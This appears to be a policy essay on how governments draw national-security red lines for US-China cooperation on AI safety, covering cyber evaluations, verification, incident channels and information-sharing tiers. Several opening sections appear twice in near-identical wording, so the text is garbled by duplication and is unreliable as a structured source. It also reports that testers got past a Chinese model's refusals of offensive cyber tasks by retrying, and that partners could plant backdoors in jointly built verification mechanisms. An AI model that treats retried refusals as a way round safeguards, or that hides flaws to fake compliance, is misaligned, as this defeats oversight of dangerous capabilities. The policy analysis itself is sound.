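# Setting national security red lines for AI cooperation: how to define what is off limits and keep it from expanding

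## What a red line for cooperation is, and what a bad one costs

In November 2026 the United States was opening talks with China on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) while making it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in New York that a new dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026). Nine days later, a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

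A government can pursue both policies at once if it has decided what to keep out of the talks. A red line for cooperation is a capability, a kind of information, an activity or a counterpart that a state excludes from cooperation in advance and does not bargain over. For instance, Washington might be willing to tell Beijing that an American model had caused a serious accident, but not how the developer trained it. Each state sets its own red lines, and the other side does not have to accept them and may not know exactly what they cover.

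### Red lines and behavioural limits

Diplomats and researchers also use "red line" for a different kind of limit, better described as a behavioural limit, which is an agreed restriction on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that nuclear weapons must stay under human control. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), the Tsinghua University scholar Sun Chenghao describes that understanding as a clear red line for military AI and calls for more that are "mutually acceptable" to both sides. President Donald Trump and Xi added another in November 2026. By Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

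Two governments have to talk to each other to agree on a behavioural limit, whereas a red line for cooperation restricts what they talk about or do together. Nuclear AI is one of the few subjects on which the two presidents have reached agreement, but someone who hears that there is "a red line on nuclear AI" could easily conclude that the subject is off limits.

Countries can cooperate on one part of a subject and keep another part off limits. Sun thinks nuclear weapons are still too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, so China and the United States can agree that a human decides on a launch and still refuse to show each other the command systems that would carry the order. Without seeing those systems, neither can check that the other is keeping its word. The scope of the 2024 agreement is unclear. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues describe it as also covering the integration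 of AI into nuclear command and control (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Sun reports only the principle of human control, and considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

### What a line can exclude

The bluntest kind of line excludes a whole subject or technology. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon are an obvious candidate, because designing a good test takes knowledge that governments keep secret. A state that excludes the whole subject need not review each document or meeting, but it also gives up any harmless work on that subject.

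A line can instead exclude a kind of information or an artefact and leave the rest of the subject open. Model weights, for example, are the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a developer's specific security measures must stay confidential, but that countries could still work on common standards for protecting weights. They cite cryptography, where countries developed shared standards through the International Organization for Standardization but kept their own implementations private. The Open Skies Treaty, which the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, drew an unusually precise line of this kind. Its members let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, which allowed aerial photography but ruled out sharper images.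 The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own.

The third possible object is a counterpart. A government may allow joint work with a civilian university but forbid the same work with an institute that has military ties. Rules often combine these objects. The November chip rule, for example, applies to particular hardware when it serves customers with headquarters or a parent company in particular countries.

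A state also has to decide how closely to work with a rival on whatever remains open. Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into "coordination", in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and "collaboration", in which parties pursue shared goals jointly. They note that scholars do not agree on these terms. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a common intent about AI without doing any joint work. For collaboration, they cite a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models.

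Collaboration exposes one side's staff, software or models to the other's, so a state may want to exclude it on a subject where it would happily coordinate. Washington and Beijing have so far announced mostly coordination. The official text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), provides for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for AI incidents. Bessent also expects the two governments to compare how they review advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Neither government would have to hand over a model to do this. But coordination still requires the governments to decide what information to share. When they announced the channel, Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China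 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other.

### Why rivals cooperate on strategic technology

States have cooperated with rivals on sensitive technology for decades, even though a red line that excluded everything might seem safest. Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons why states cooperate.

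Some risks cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. The United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, because criminals can move the money out of either country's reach. Sun sees AI similarly, listing loss of control over advanced systems, biological risks and use by terrorists among the dangers neither country can deal with alone.

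Fear of accidental escalation is another reason for rivals to cooperate. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered the United States too. The transfer was possible because both governments saw the benefit and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, which might not have been true of a more elaborate lock.

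Rivals also cooperate to share costs. Competing powers work together on the fusion project ITER because the technology is expensive and difficult, although in 2025 the project was running nine years late. Sharing costs seems to me the weakest reason to cooperate on AI, because the pooled money would help buy the capability over which the two governments compete.

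## What a red line for cooperation is, and what a bad one costs

In November 2026 the United States was opening talks with China on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) while making it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in New York that a new dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026). On 19 November a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

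A government can pursue both policies at once if it has decided what to keep out of the talks. A red line for cooperation is a capability, a kind of information, an activity or a counterpart that a state excludes from cooperation in advance and will not bargain over. The United States might be willing to tell China that an American model had caused a serious accident, but not how the developer trained it. A state sets its own red lines, and the other side need not accept them and may not know exactly what they exclude.

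### Red lines and behavioural limits

Diplomats and researchers also use "red line" in a different sense, for behavioural limits, which are agreed limits on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that nuclear weapons must stay under human control. The Tsinghua University scholar Sun Chenghao describes that understanding as a clear red line for military AI. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) also wants the two countries to identify further red lines that both can accept. President Donald Trump and Xi added one in November 2026, agreeing that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

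A red line for cooperation restricts what two governments discuss or do together. It is different from a behavioural limit, which governments can agree on only by talking to each other. Someone who hears of "a red line on nuclear AI" could easily conclude that the subject is closed to discussion, but it is one of the few on which American and Chinese presidents have reached agreement.

The same subject can include both an area for cooperation and a red line. Sun thinks nuclear weapons are still too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, so China and the United States can agree that a human decides on a launch and still refuse to show each other the command systems that would carry the order. Neither can then check that the other is keeping its word. It is also unclear how much the 2024 agreement covers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*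 (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun reports only the principle of human control, and considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic.

### What a line can exclude

The bluntest red line excludes a whole subject or technology. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon are an obvious candidate, because they involve knowledge that governments keep secret. A state that excludes a subject does not have to examine each document or meeting, but it gives up any harmless work within it.

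A line can instead exclude a kind of information or an artefact while still allowing cooperation on the subject. Protecting model weights is one example. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a developer's particular security measures must stay confidential, but that countries could still work on common standards for protecting weights. They cite cryptography, where countries developed shared standards through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and kept their own implementations private.

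The Open Skies Treaty, which the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, drew a line of this kind with unusual precision. Its members let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors no sharper than an agreed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own.

A red line can also exclude a particular partner. A government may allow joint work with a civilian university but forbid the same work with an institute that has military ties. Rules often combine these kinds of limits. For example, the November chip rule applies to particular hardware when it serves companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in particular countries.

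A state also has to decide how closely it will work with a rival in the areas it leaves open. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and "collaboration" for parties that pursue shared goals jointly. Cooperation covers both, though they note that scholars do not agree on these terms. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a common intent about AI without doing any joint work. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

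Collaboration can give one side access to the other's staff, software or models, so a state may want to rule it out on a subject where it would willingly coordinate. Washington and Beijing have so far announced mostly coordination. The official Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), provides for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for AI incidents. Bessent also expects the two governments to compare how they review advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Neither has to hand over a model to do that. Coordination still requires deciding what information to share. When the two sides announced the channel, it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each government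 would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

### Why rivals cooperate on strategic technology

States have cooperated with rivals on sensitive technology for decades, even though a line that excluded everything might seem safest. Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons for this cooperation.

Some risks cross borders, and no single state can manage them. The United States and China have agreed to work together against one such risk, money laundering through cryptocurrency. Sun sees AI similarly, and lists loss of control over advanced systems, biological risks and use by terrorists among the dangers that call for joint attention.

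Rivals also cooperate because they fear accidental escalation. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. The transfer was possible because both governments saw the benefit and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Explaining a more elaborate device might have revealed them.

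Rivals also cooperate to share costs. Competing powers work together on the fusion project ITER because the technology is expensive and difficult, although by 2025 the project was running nine years late. Cost is probably the weakest of these reasons for AI, since pooled money would help buy the capability the two governments are competing over.

Bessent's case for an incident channel rests on the first two. He spoke of "common threats" and of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*).

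Researchers and companies cooperate far more than their governments do, for reasons of their own such as a colleague's expertise or access to a market. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that in AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American authors, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. Microsoft's research laboratory in China, which opened in 1998, helped the Chinese technology industry grow, and in 2015 a team there introduced the deep residual network, a design that advanced AI worldwide. A government's red line therefore usually affects work already under way, much of which no ministry sees.

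### Two ways to draw it badly

A line that is too narrow lets capability or secrets leak through the cooperation it permits. The leak can come from work that everyone involved regards as safety research. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of tests that measure how well a model can help with cyberattacks. A developer could also use such a test to train a model to be better at them. Another example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In a few cases its findings have inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips. An exchange on interpretability could therefore unintentionally undo some of the effect of the chip controls.

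Joint research can leak secrets through the work itself as well as through its results. To estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in depth, and a rival who joins the project learns about it too. Bucknall and colleagues add that a partner could sabotage the work, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software the two sides build together.

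The harm from a leak depends partly on how long the secret would have lasted anyway. Chinese researchers are highly skilled, and RAND concedes that they would probably discover most of the same things eventually, but it argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. That is a reasonable argument for guarding insights that speed up development, but it does little to justify withholding a definition of "AI incident".

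A red line that is too wide blocks work that would have made both sides safer. The main evidence is the history of permissive action links. RAND attributes the success with the Soviet Union partly to earlier contact between experts. There had been no such contact with China and Pakistan, and this impeded cooperation even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. If AI is similar, a government that forbids low-level contact today may have nobody to call in a crisis and not know whom to believe.

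The Pakistani case is not clear evidence for this, however, because American policymakers also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk. The refusal was therefore partly a judgement about harm, right or wrong, which more meetings between experts might not have changed. RAND extends the argument to AI only on the condition that the same principles hold there.

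Other losses from a wide line are more immediate. When RAND published its commentary in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing the idea, so US officials had something to learn from China. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials have argued more bluntly that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. On that view, a line meant to protect national security can deprive a government of intelligence it wants.

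A government can make both mistakes with one red line. Suppose it bars its staff from discussing incident definitions with Chinese officials but lets its laboratories publish the cyberattack test described above. It would lose a useful conversation without protecting anything. Making the whole line stricter or looser would not help, because the line excludes the wrong things.

### Non-negotiable does not mean never reviewed

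A red line is non-negotiable if a rival cannot get what the line excludes by offering something in return. This matters because if Washington were willing to trade chips for safety cooperation, Beijing would have a reason to withhold cooperation until it got the chips, even when cooperating was in its own interest.

A state can still change the line for its own reasons. In November 2026 Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips and that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. That same week the Commerce Department changed the rules on remote access. Washington was revising its own controls while holding firm towards Beijing, and the two are compatible.

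States have good reason to review their red lines, because a technology's sensitivity changes. Bucknall and colleagues warn that measures that seemed sufficient when nobody considered a technology sensitive, as with AI in the early 2000s, may become inadequate once the security risks are evident. Sensitivity can also fall, since withholding a method achieves nothing once it has been published in a journal or the rival has worked it out. An official who reads "non-negotiable" as "permanent" will keep guarding things the rival has had for years.

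### The instruments

Governments enforce red lines mostly through instruments they had before AI became a security concern. Classification restricts information to people the government has cleared to see it. Export control requires a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to a foreign country or person. The American list is the Commerce Control List, and EconoTimes reported that Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to their own catalogue. Investment screening lets a government examine foreign stakes in its companies, as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States does. Research security rules ask academics to consider how others might misuse their results and whether a collaborator has military links. The agreed agenda of a dialogue can also exclude a subject. The September 2026 talks on an incident alert system did not include chip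 export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Bucknall and colleagues found detailed public guidance for academics and companies, but little on how governments manage the risks of dealing directly with a rival. Few of these instruments are tailored to a particular technology. A researcher can check a co-author's name against every sanctions list and still not know whether their joint work on interpretability would make the rival's models cheaper to run.

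## Testing whether a form of cooperation would do harm

A researcher who has cleared a co-author's name still has to judge the work itself. Bucknall and colleagues suggest weighing four risks before cooperating with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could advance the global frontier, making the most capable AI systems anywhere more capable as a side effect.
- It could advance the rival in particular, through its results or through the knowledge and resources that partners share along the way.
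- It could expose other sensitive information, about a strategic technology or system outside AI.
- It could give a partner an opening to do harm, for instance by sabotaging the work or misusing shared computers.

A state that leads in AI will usually worry most about helping its rival catch up. A gain that everyone shares doesn't change who leads, but it can still bring dangerous capabilities closer. Bucknall and colleagues note that this risk could be a reason not to do the research at all, even alone. A red line for cooperation is then the wrong remedy, because a domestic laboratory could still do the same work and publish it.

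### How safety research makes models more capable

Many methods that make a model safer also make it better at other things. Researchers call this capability spillover, and RAND's most direct example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. The model gives dangerous advice less often if raters mark it down, and becomes more useful if they prefer clear and accurate answers. RAND adds that raters could reward Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality.

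A red line around RLHF would achieve nothing today. Developers everywhere know the method, and *Safe RLHF* (2023), which Bucknall and colleagues cite on the method's double effect, came from a team at Peking University.

Cyberattack tests can also be used to train models to attack computer networks, because a good test provides the tasks and the reliable way of checking success that such training requires. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one such test. The institute built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and counts how many steps a model completes in a 32-step attack. The full attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A developer with a copy of the network could run a model on it thousands of times and reinforce whatever got it further. The institute can publish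 the scores without sharing the network.

Even a test on a harmless subject can involve an elicitation method, a technique for drawing out a model's strongest performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction helps testers find the upper limit of what a model can do, but it also markedly improved performance on many ordinary tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products.

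Interpretability research is harder to judge in advance than a cyberattack test, because an official can see what someone might train with the test but can't know whether interpretability findings will lead to a more efficient model design two years later. The few cases where this has happened are weak grounds for excluding the whole field, though they justify more care with unpublished findings than with published ones.

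Safety research can also increase danger when it succeeds. RAND compares it to giving a reckless driver seatbelts and brakes. If China's AI became more controllable, its armed forces might use it in more weapons, and those systems might be safer than before but still unreliable enough to start a crisis. This argument is hard to limit because it applies to almost any help with safety, and RAND accepts that it applies to some non-technical exchanges too. It is most persuasive when there is evidence that a rival is avoiding a dangerous use because it does not trust its own systems.

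### Four areas of safety research

Bucknall and colleagues assess their four risks in four areas where researchers or governments have proposed or already begun cooperation. They rate each risk as minimal, moderate or in between.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
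| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a training run used. Confirming that figure does not improve the model. Some mathematical verification methods could reveal properties that even the developers did not know about, but the partners can avoid those methods and check only properties that both sides already know. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited its surveillance aircraft to agreed sensors.

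Other secrets are harder to protect during verification. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems. Building a checking mechanism into a chip could require detailed knowledge of the chip, though some proposed mechanisms would not. A partner could also hide a flaw in a jointly designed mechanism and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such mechanisms in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

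Protocols are written procedures, such as those for reporting an accident. They get the lowest risk rating throughout because they record what the parties already know and can be written without access to an AI system. If a procedure would require secret information, the parties can leave that subject out. The remaining danger is political, because states and companies use standards to favour themselves. World Trade Organization rules tell countries to prefer international standards to domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese organisations largely pushed through certain international telecommunications standards, and the rules then gave them cover to impose those standards on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception.

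Infrastructure includes shared computers and the software that researchers use to run experiments. Almost all of it is general-purpose, so a partner could use it to build more capable models, but it would add little because plenty of other infrastructure exists. The other partners are also more likely to notice this on a shared system. The larger risks are that connecting to national infrastructure reveals how it works, that someone tampers with the software, or that a partner uses computers meant for safety experiments to develop something harmful.

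Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. They measure capability rather than add to it, but they can involve methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and a numerical score helps anyone trying to build the dangerous ability being measured. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard. Writing test questions together gives a partner little chance to do harm, but running tests together gives it more, because it may get access to the model and to the systems on which the tests run.

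Verification and protocols therefore come out as the easier areas, mainly because the partners can confine the work to things they both know, which is harder with a shared computer cluster or a weapons test. Still, no area is rated worse than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say that governments need not avoid infrastructure and evaluations.

A single rating can also cover very different projects. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content requires no state secrets, yet it falls in the same row as testing whether a model can help build a nerve agent. Evaluation software such as Britain's Inspect, which provides a common framework for running tests, carries little of the risk of a shared cluster. An official who excluded all "evaluations" because of the table would lose harmless work as well as dangerous work. The table is more useful as a checklist for a particular project.

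The ratings are also judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not derive them from a record of past leaks, and other experts might rate some of them differently. The paper gives no rule for combining the ratings, so an official has to decide whether one moderate risk outweighs three minimal ones. It does not claim that its list of four risks is complete. It also leaves the specific benefits of cooperation in each area to later research, so a project with the lowest rating on all four risks may still not be worth doing.

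### The nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, the United States helped the Soviet Union adopt permissive action links, which are locks for nuclear weapons. The case shows why the benefits and the recipient matter. Bucknall and colleagues take it from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of how states transfer nuclear safety and security technology.

The transfer looks acceptable on the four risks alone. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful, and the United States gained nothing from being the only country whose weapons were hard to set off without permission. Soviet engineers could study the basic design and build their own locks without trusting American hardware.

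The early locks were also simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Some AI safety measures are harder than others to explain without revealing details of the system they protect. Sharing an accident reporting form would reveal almost nothing about any model, but sharing a monitoring system designed around one model's inner workings could reveal a lot.

The United States did not give China and Pakistan the same help, and RAND attributes this partly to the lack of earlier contact between experts. But American locks were far more sophisticated by 1998, when Pakistan first tested a nuclear weapon, than in the early 1960s, so it is difficult to say how much of the difference came from the technology and how much from the relationship.

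American policymakers feared that better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, making the situation more dangerous overall. This fear does not fit neatly under any of the four risks, because it was a prediction about how Pakistan would behave once it had the locks, not a concern about better warheads, leaks or sabotage. An official considering a transfer of AI safety technology has to make the same kind of prediction, and cannot get it from a technical review of the item.

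### What else to ask before refusing

Withholding something works only if the rival cannot get it elsewhere. Export-control officials call this the problem of foreign availability. The rival might turn to journals, its own researchers, a supplier in a third country or, for AI, the product itself. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

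That finding can support two opposite conclusions about talks. If Chinese developers can learn from an American model by querying it, keeping the same knowledge out of a meeting between officials protects very little. But if their progress depends on that access, they might not have got as far alone, and cutting it off could slow them down. In either case, the place to stop the loss is where customers use the model, and a red line for cooperation has no effect there.

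The next step is to estimate how much time disclosure would save the rival. This can be much less than the overall gap between the two countries' models. Suppose Chinese engineers are already working on a method and would have it in two months. If American developers shared it today, they would lose two months of exclusive use, even if the best Chinese model is eight months behind. That loss matters more for a method that speeds up all later research than for one that improves a single product.

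It also matters whether a government can take back what it has shared. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and UK AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards and run the model where no one can monitor it. Nobody can recall an explanation or a set of test questions either. But a host can withdraw access by closing an account or disconnecting a visitor from a computer. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments in which partners can run an evaluation while the test data stays private. When officials are unsure about a project, it is safer to start with access they can withdraw than to hand over a copy.

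Finally, refusing to cooperate can also do harm. If one side designs a verification method alone, the other may not trust it, which may rule out any agreement that depends on it. Refusing to discuss safeguards can also leave weak safeguards in models that people at home use. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track.

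### When the rival's models are close behind

All these answers depend on how advanced the rival already is. Most Chinese laboratories now publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission. Luong argues that this openness helps them innovate close to the frontier despite a serious shortage of computing power.

Estimates of the remaining gap vary. On an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026; Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, the same model performed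 about as well as a leading closed model released five months earlier. On the simulated corporate network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyber skills.

The choice of test explains some of this disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A model can do misleadingly well on a public test if its training data included the questions, so the private tests are probably a better guide to real ability.

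The gap can be wider in the abilities that most concern a security official. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a rival model, Kimi K3, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that British and American government testers examined the model together and found it well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, although it was the best open-weight model so far. The size of the gap is uncertain because CAISI based its cyber estimate for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

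Most of these measurements date from the spring and summer of 2026 and compare models that developers had made available to outsiders. They are little help in estimating how far behind a rival is on a technique that an American laboratory uses only internally, where the effective lead could be longer.

The case for refusing joint cyber testing with China depends on how far the Chinese model lags behind American ones and whether its weights are public. If the model were private and far behind, American testers could learn about it only by gaining access to it, and Chinese testers could learn a great deal from American methods, so refusing would be easy to defend. Once the weights are public, American testers can download the model and examine it without China's help. If the model also nearly matches the American ones, its developers have less to learn from a general testing method.

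At the same time, the downside of having no contact grows, because anyone can use a dangerous ability in a published model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. Such models are also cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the American model it roughly matched in performance.

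Sharing better safeguards would fix only part of this, since anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass them. Cooperation is more valuable before release, while the developer can still keep the weights private. American and Chinese officials could discuss what a developer should test for then, and what result should make it hold a model back, without exchanging the test network or the elicitation methods. The network and methods would still be worth protecting, because the American lead in offensive cyber skills appears to be larger than its overall lead in AI.

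### Whether rivals will find it anyway

RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, in reply to people who see the narrow gap as a reason to withhold nothing because Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of the same things. Events in 2026 give RAND's argument some support. In April, UK AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those it tested in 2025. AISI treats this time as a period in which defenders can use the strongest models to prepare, before attackers have similar ones without safeguards. If several months are enough to repair many vulnerabilities, delaying a rival by that long has real value even though the rival gets there in the end.

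But withholding a method that prevents accidents could leave Chinese developers without it for the same few months, while they continue to release powerful models. A short delay is worth imposing when the method mainly adds capability, but it does harm when the method mainly prevents accidents that could spread across borders.

There is a large class of secrets that rivals cannot discover through laboratory research. Chinese researchers can work out an AI training method on their own because it depends on facts about computers and mathematics that are the same everywhere. They cannot find out this way which parts of the American electricity grid run on outdated software, but they could learn this from a joint study of AI-assisted attacks on the grid. The length of the American lead in AI has no bearing on whether to keep that information out of the project.

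## Finding the governance work that can stay open

AI governance covers the rules, procedures and institutions that determine how people develop, test and release AI systems. Much of what officials would discuss about it is already public, since governments publish most of their rules so that companies can follow them. But these officials also handle material they would never publish, such as a safety institute's test results for a model still months from release. They therefore need a way to sort what is safe to share from what isn't, even in exchanges labeled "governance".

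### A method for sharing with partners

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a simple approach. Lara Thurnherr, of King's College London, wrote the paper for the British and American AI safety institutes, which had better access to leading developers than their foreign counterparts and had to decide how much information to pass on to an international network of such institutes.

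The method applies to information that would do some good if shared, by building trust, by making other institutes better at their work, or by bringing countries closer to agreement about the risks. An official then asks two questions:

- Does the information include anything proprietary or sensitive, such as a company's trade secrets?
- If it leaked, could it advance capability research or increase national security risks?

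Each answer can be no, unclear or yes. If both are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either is yes, it withholds the information from the network for now, though it might still tell one trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case, depending on domestic priorities.

Asking the first question protects the institutes as well as the companies. Thurnherr points out that the institutes rely on developers' goodwill for access to models. A company whose secrets ended up abroad could stop cooperating, and an institute without legal powers might not even know what to ask for.

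Thurnherr sorts 14 categories into three tiers, which she calls "no brainers", the "gray area" and "high trust" information. She graded them only for the network and did not consider a rival as a recipient. The gradings for a rival in the table below come from applying her two questions to that case.

| Category | Tier for network partners | For a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional lessons and strategy | No brainer | Share lessons, withhold unpublished research plans |
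| Evaluation standards | No brainer | Share, except details specific to weapons tests |
| Risk management standards | No brainer | Share |
| Evaluation infrastructure | No brainer | Share software that is already public |
| AI incident definitions | No brainer | Share |
| Preliminary safety and evaluation research | Gray area | Usually withhold until published |
| Pre-deployment test results, after release | Gray area | Share published summaries only |
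| Post-deployment test results | Gray area | Share published summaries only |
| Risk estimates and capability forecasts | Gray area | Withhold unless public |
| Detailed evaluation methods | Gray area | Withhold for weapons and cyberattacks, otherwise case by case |
| Cyber incidents at AI companies | High trust | Withhold, apart from a brief warning in an emergency |
| Pre-deployment test results, before release | High trust | Withhold |
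| Pre-deployment access to models | High trust | Withhold |
| Proprietary model information, such as weights | High trust | Withhold |

Most of the gray area becomes off limits when a rival takes part. Thurnherr's second question is about what would happen if information leaked out of the network, but a participating rival would receive the information directly. A forecast of what next year's models will be able to do might help a partner prepare, but it would also show a competitor which abilities American testers expect to see first.

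The "no brainer" category of institutional lessons has to be divided. Thurnherr includes research agendas and open questions in it because partners who know each other's plans can avoid duplicating work, but a rival could read the same agenda as a list of problems that the Americans consider important and unsolved. Evaluation infrastructure stays open because her example, the British testing software Inspect, is available for anyone to download.

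Limited cooperation on cyber incidents can stay open. If criminals stole a dangerous model from an American laboratory, the Chinese government might need to know. A detailed report would show a rival how to break into the laboratory, but a short notice through the planned US–China incident channel would reveal little about its defences.

The benefits also change when the partner is a rival. Thurnherr counts any improvement in another institute's testing as a gain. A rival's improved testing is still a gain if it catches a dangerous model before release, but it does harm if it shows the rival's armed forces how they could use the model.

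Thurnherr says her categories are too general and need splitting, and that the framework will need frequent adaptation. She also relied on judgement to place items in the categories, without any record of what institutes had shared and what harm followed.

### What became of the network

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United Kingdom coordinates it.

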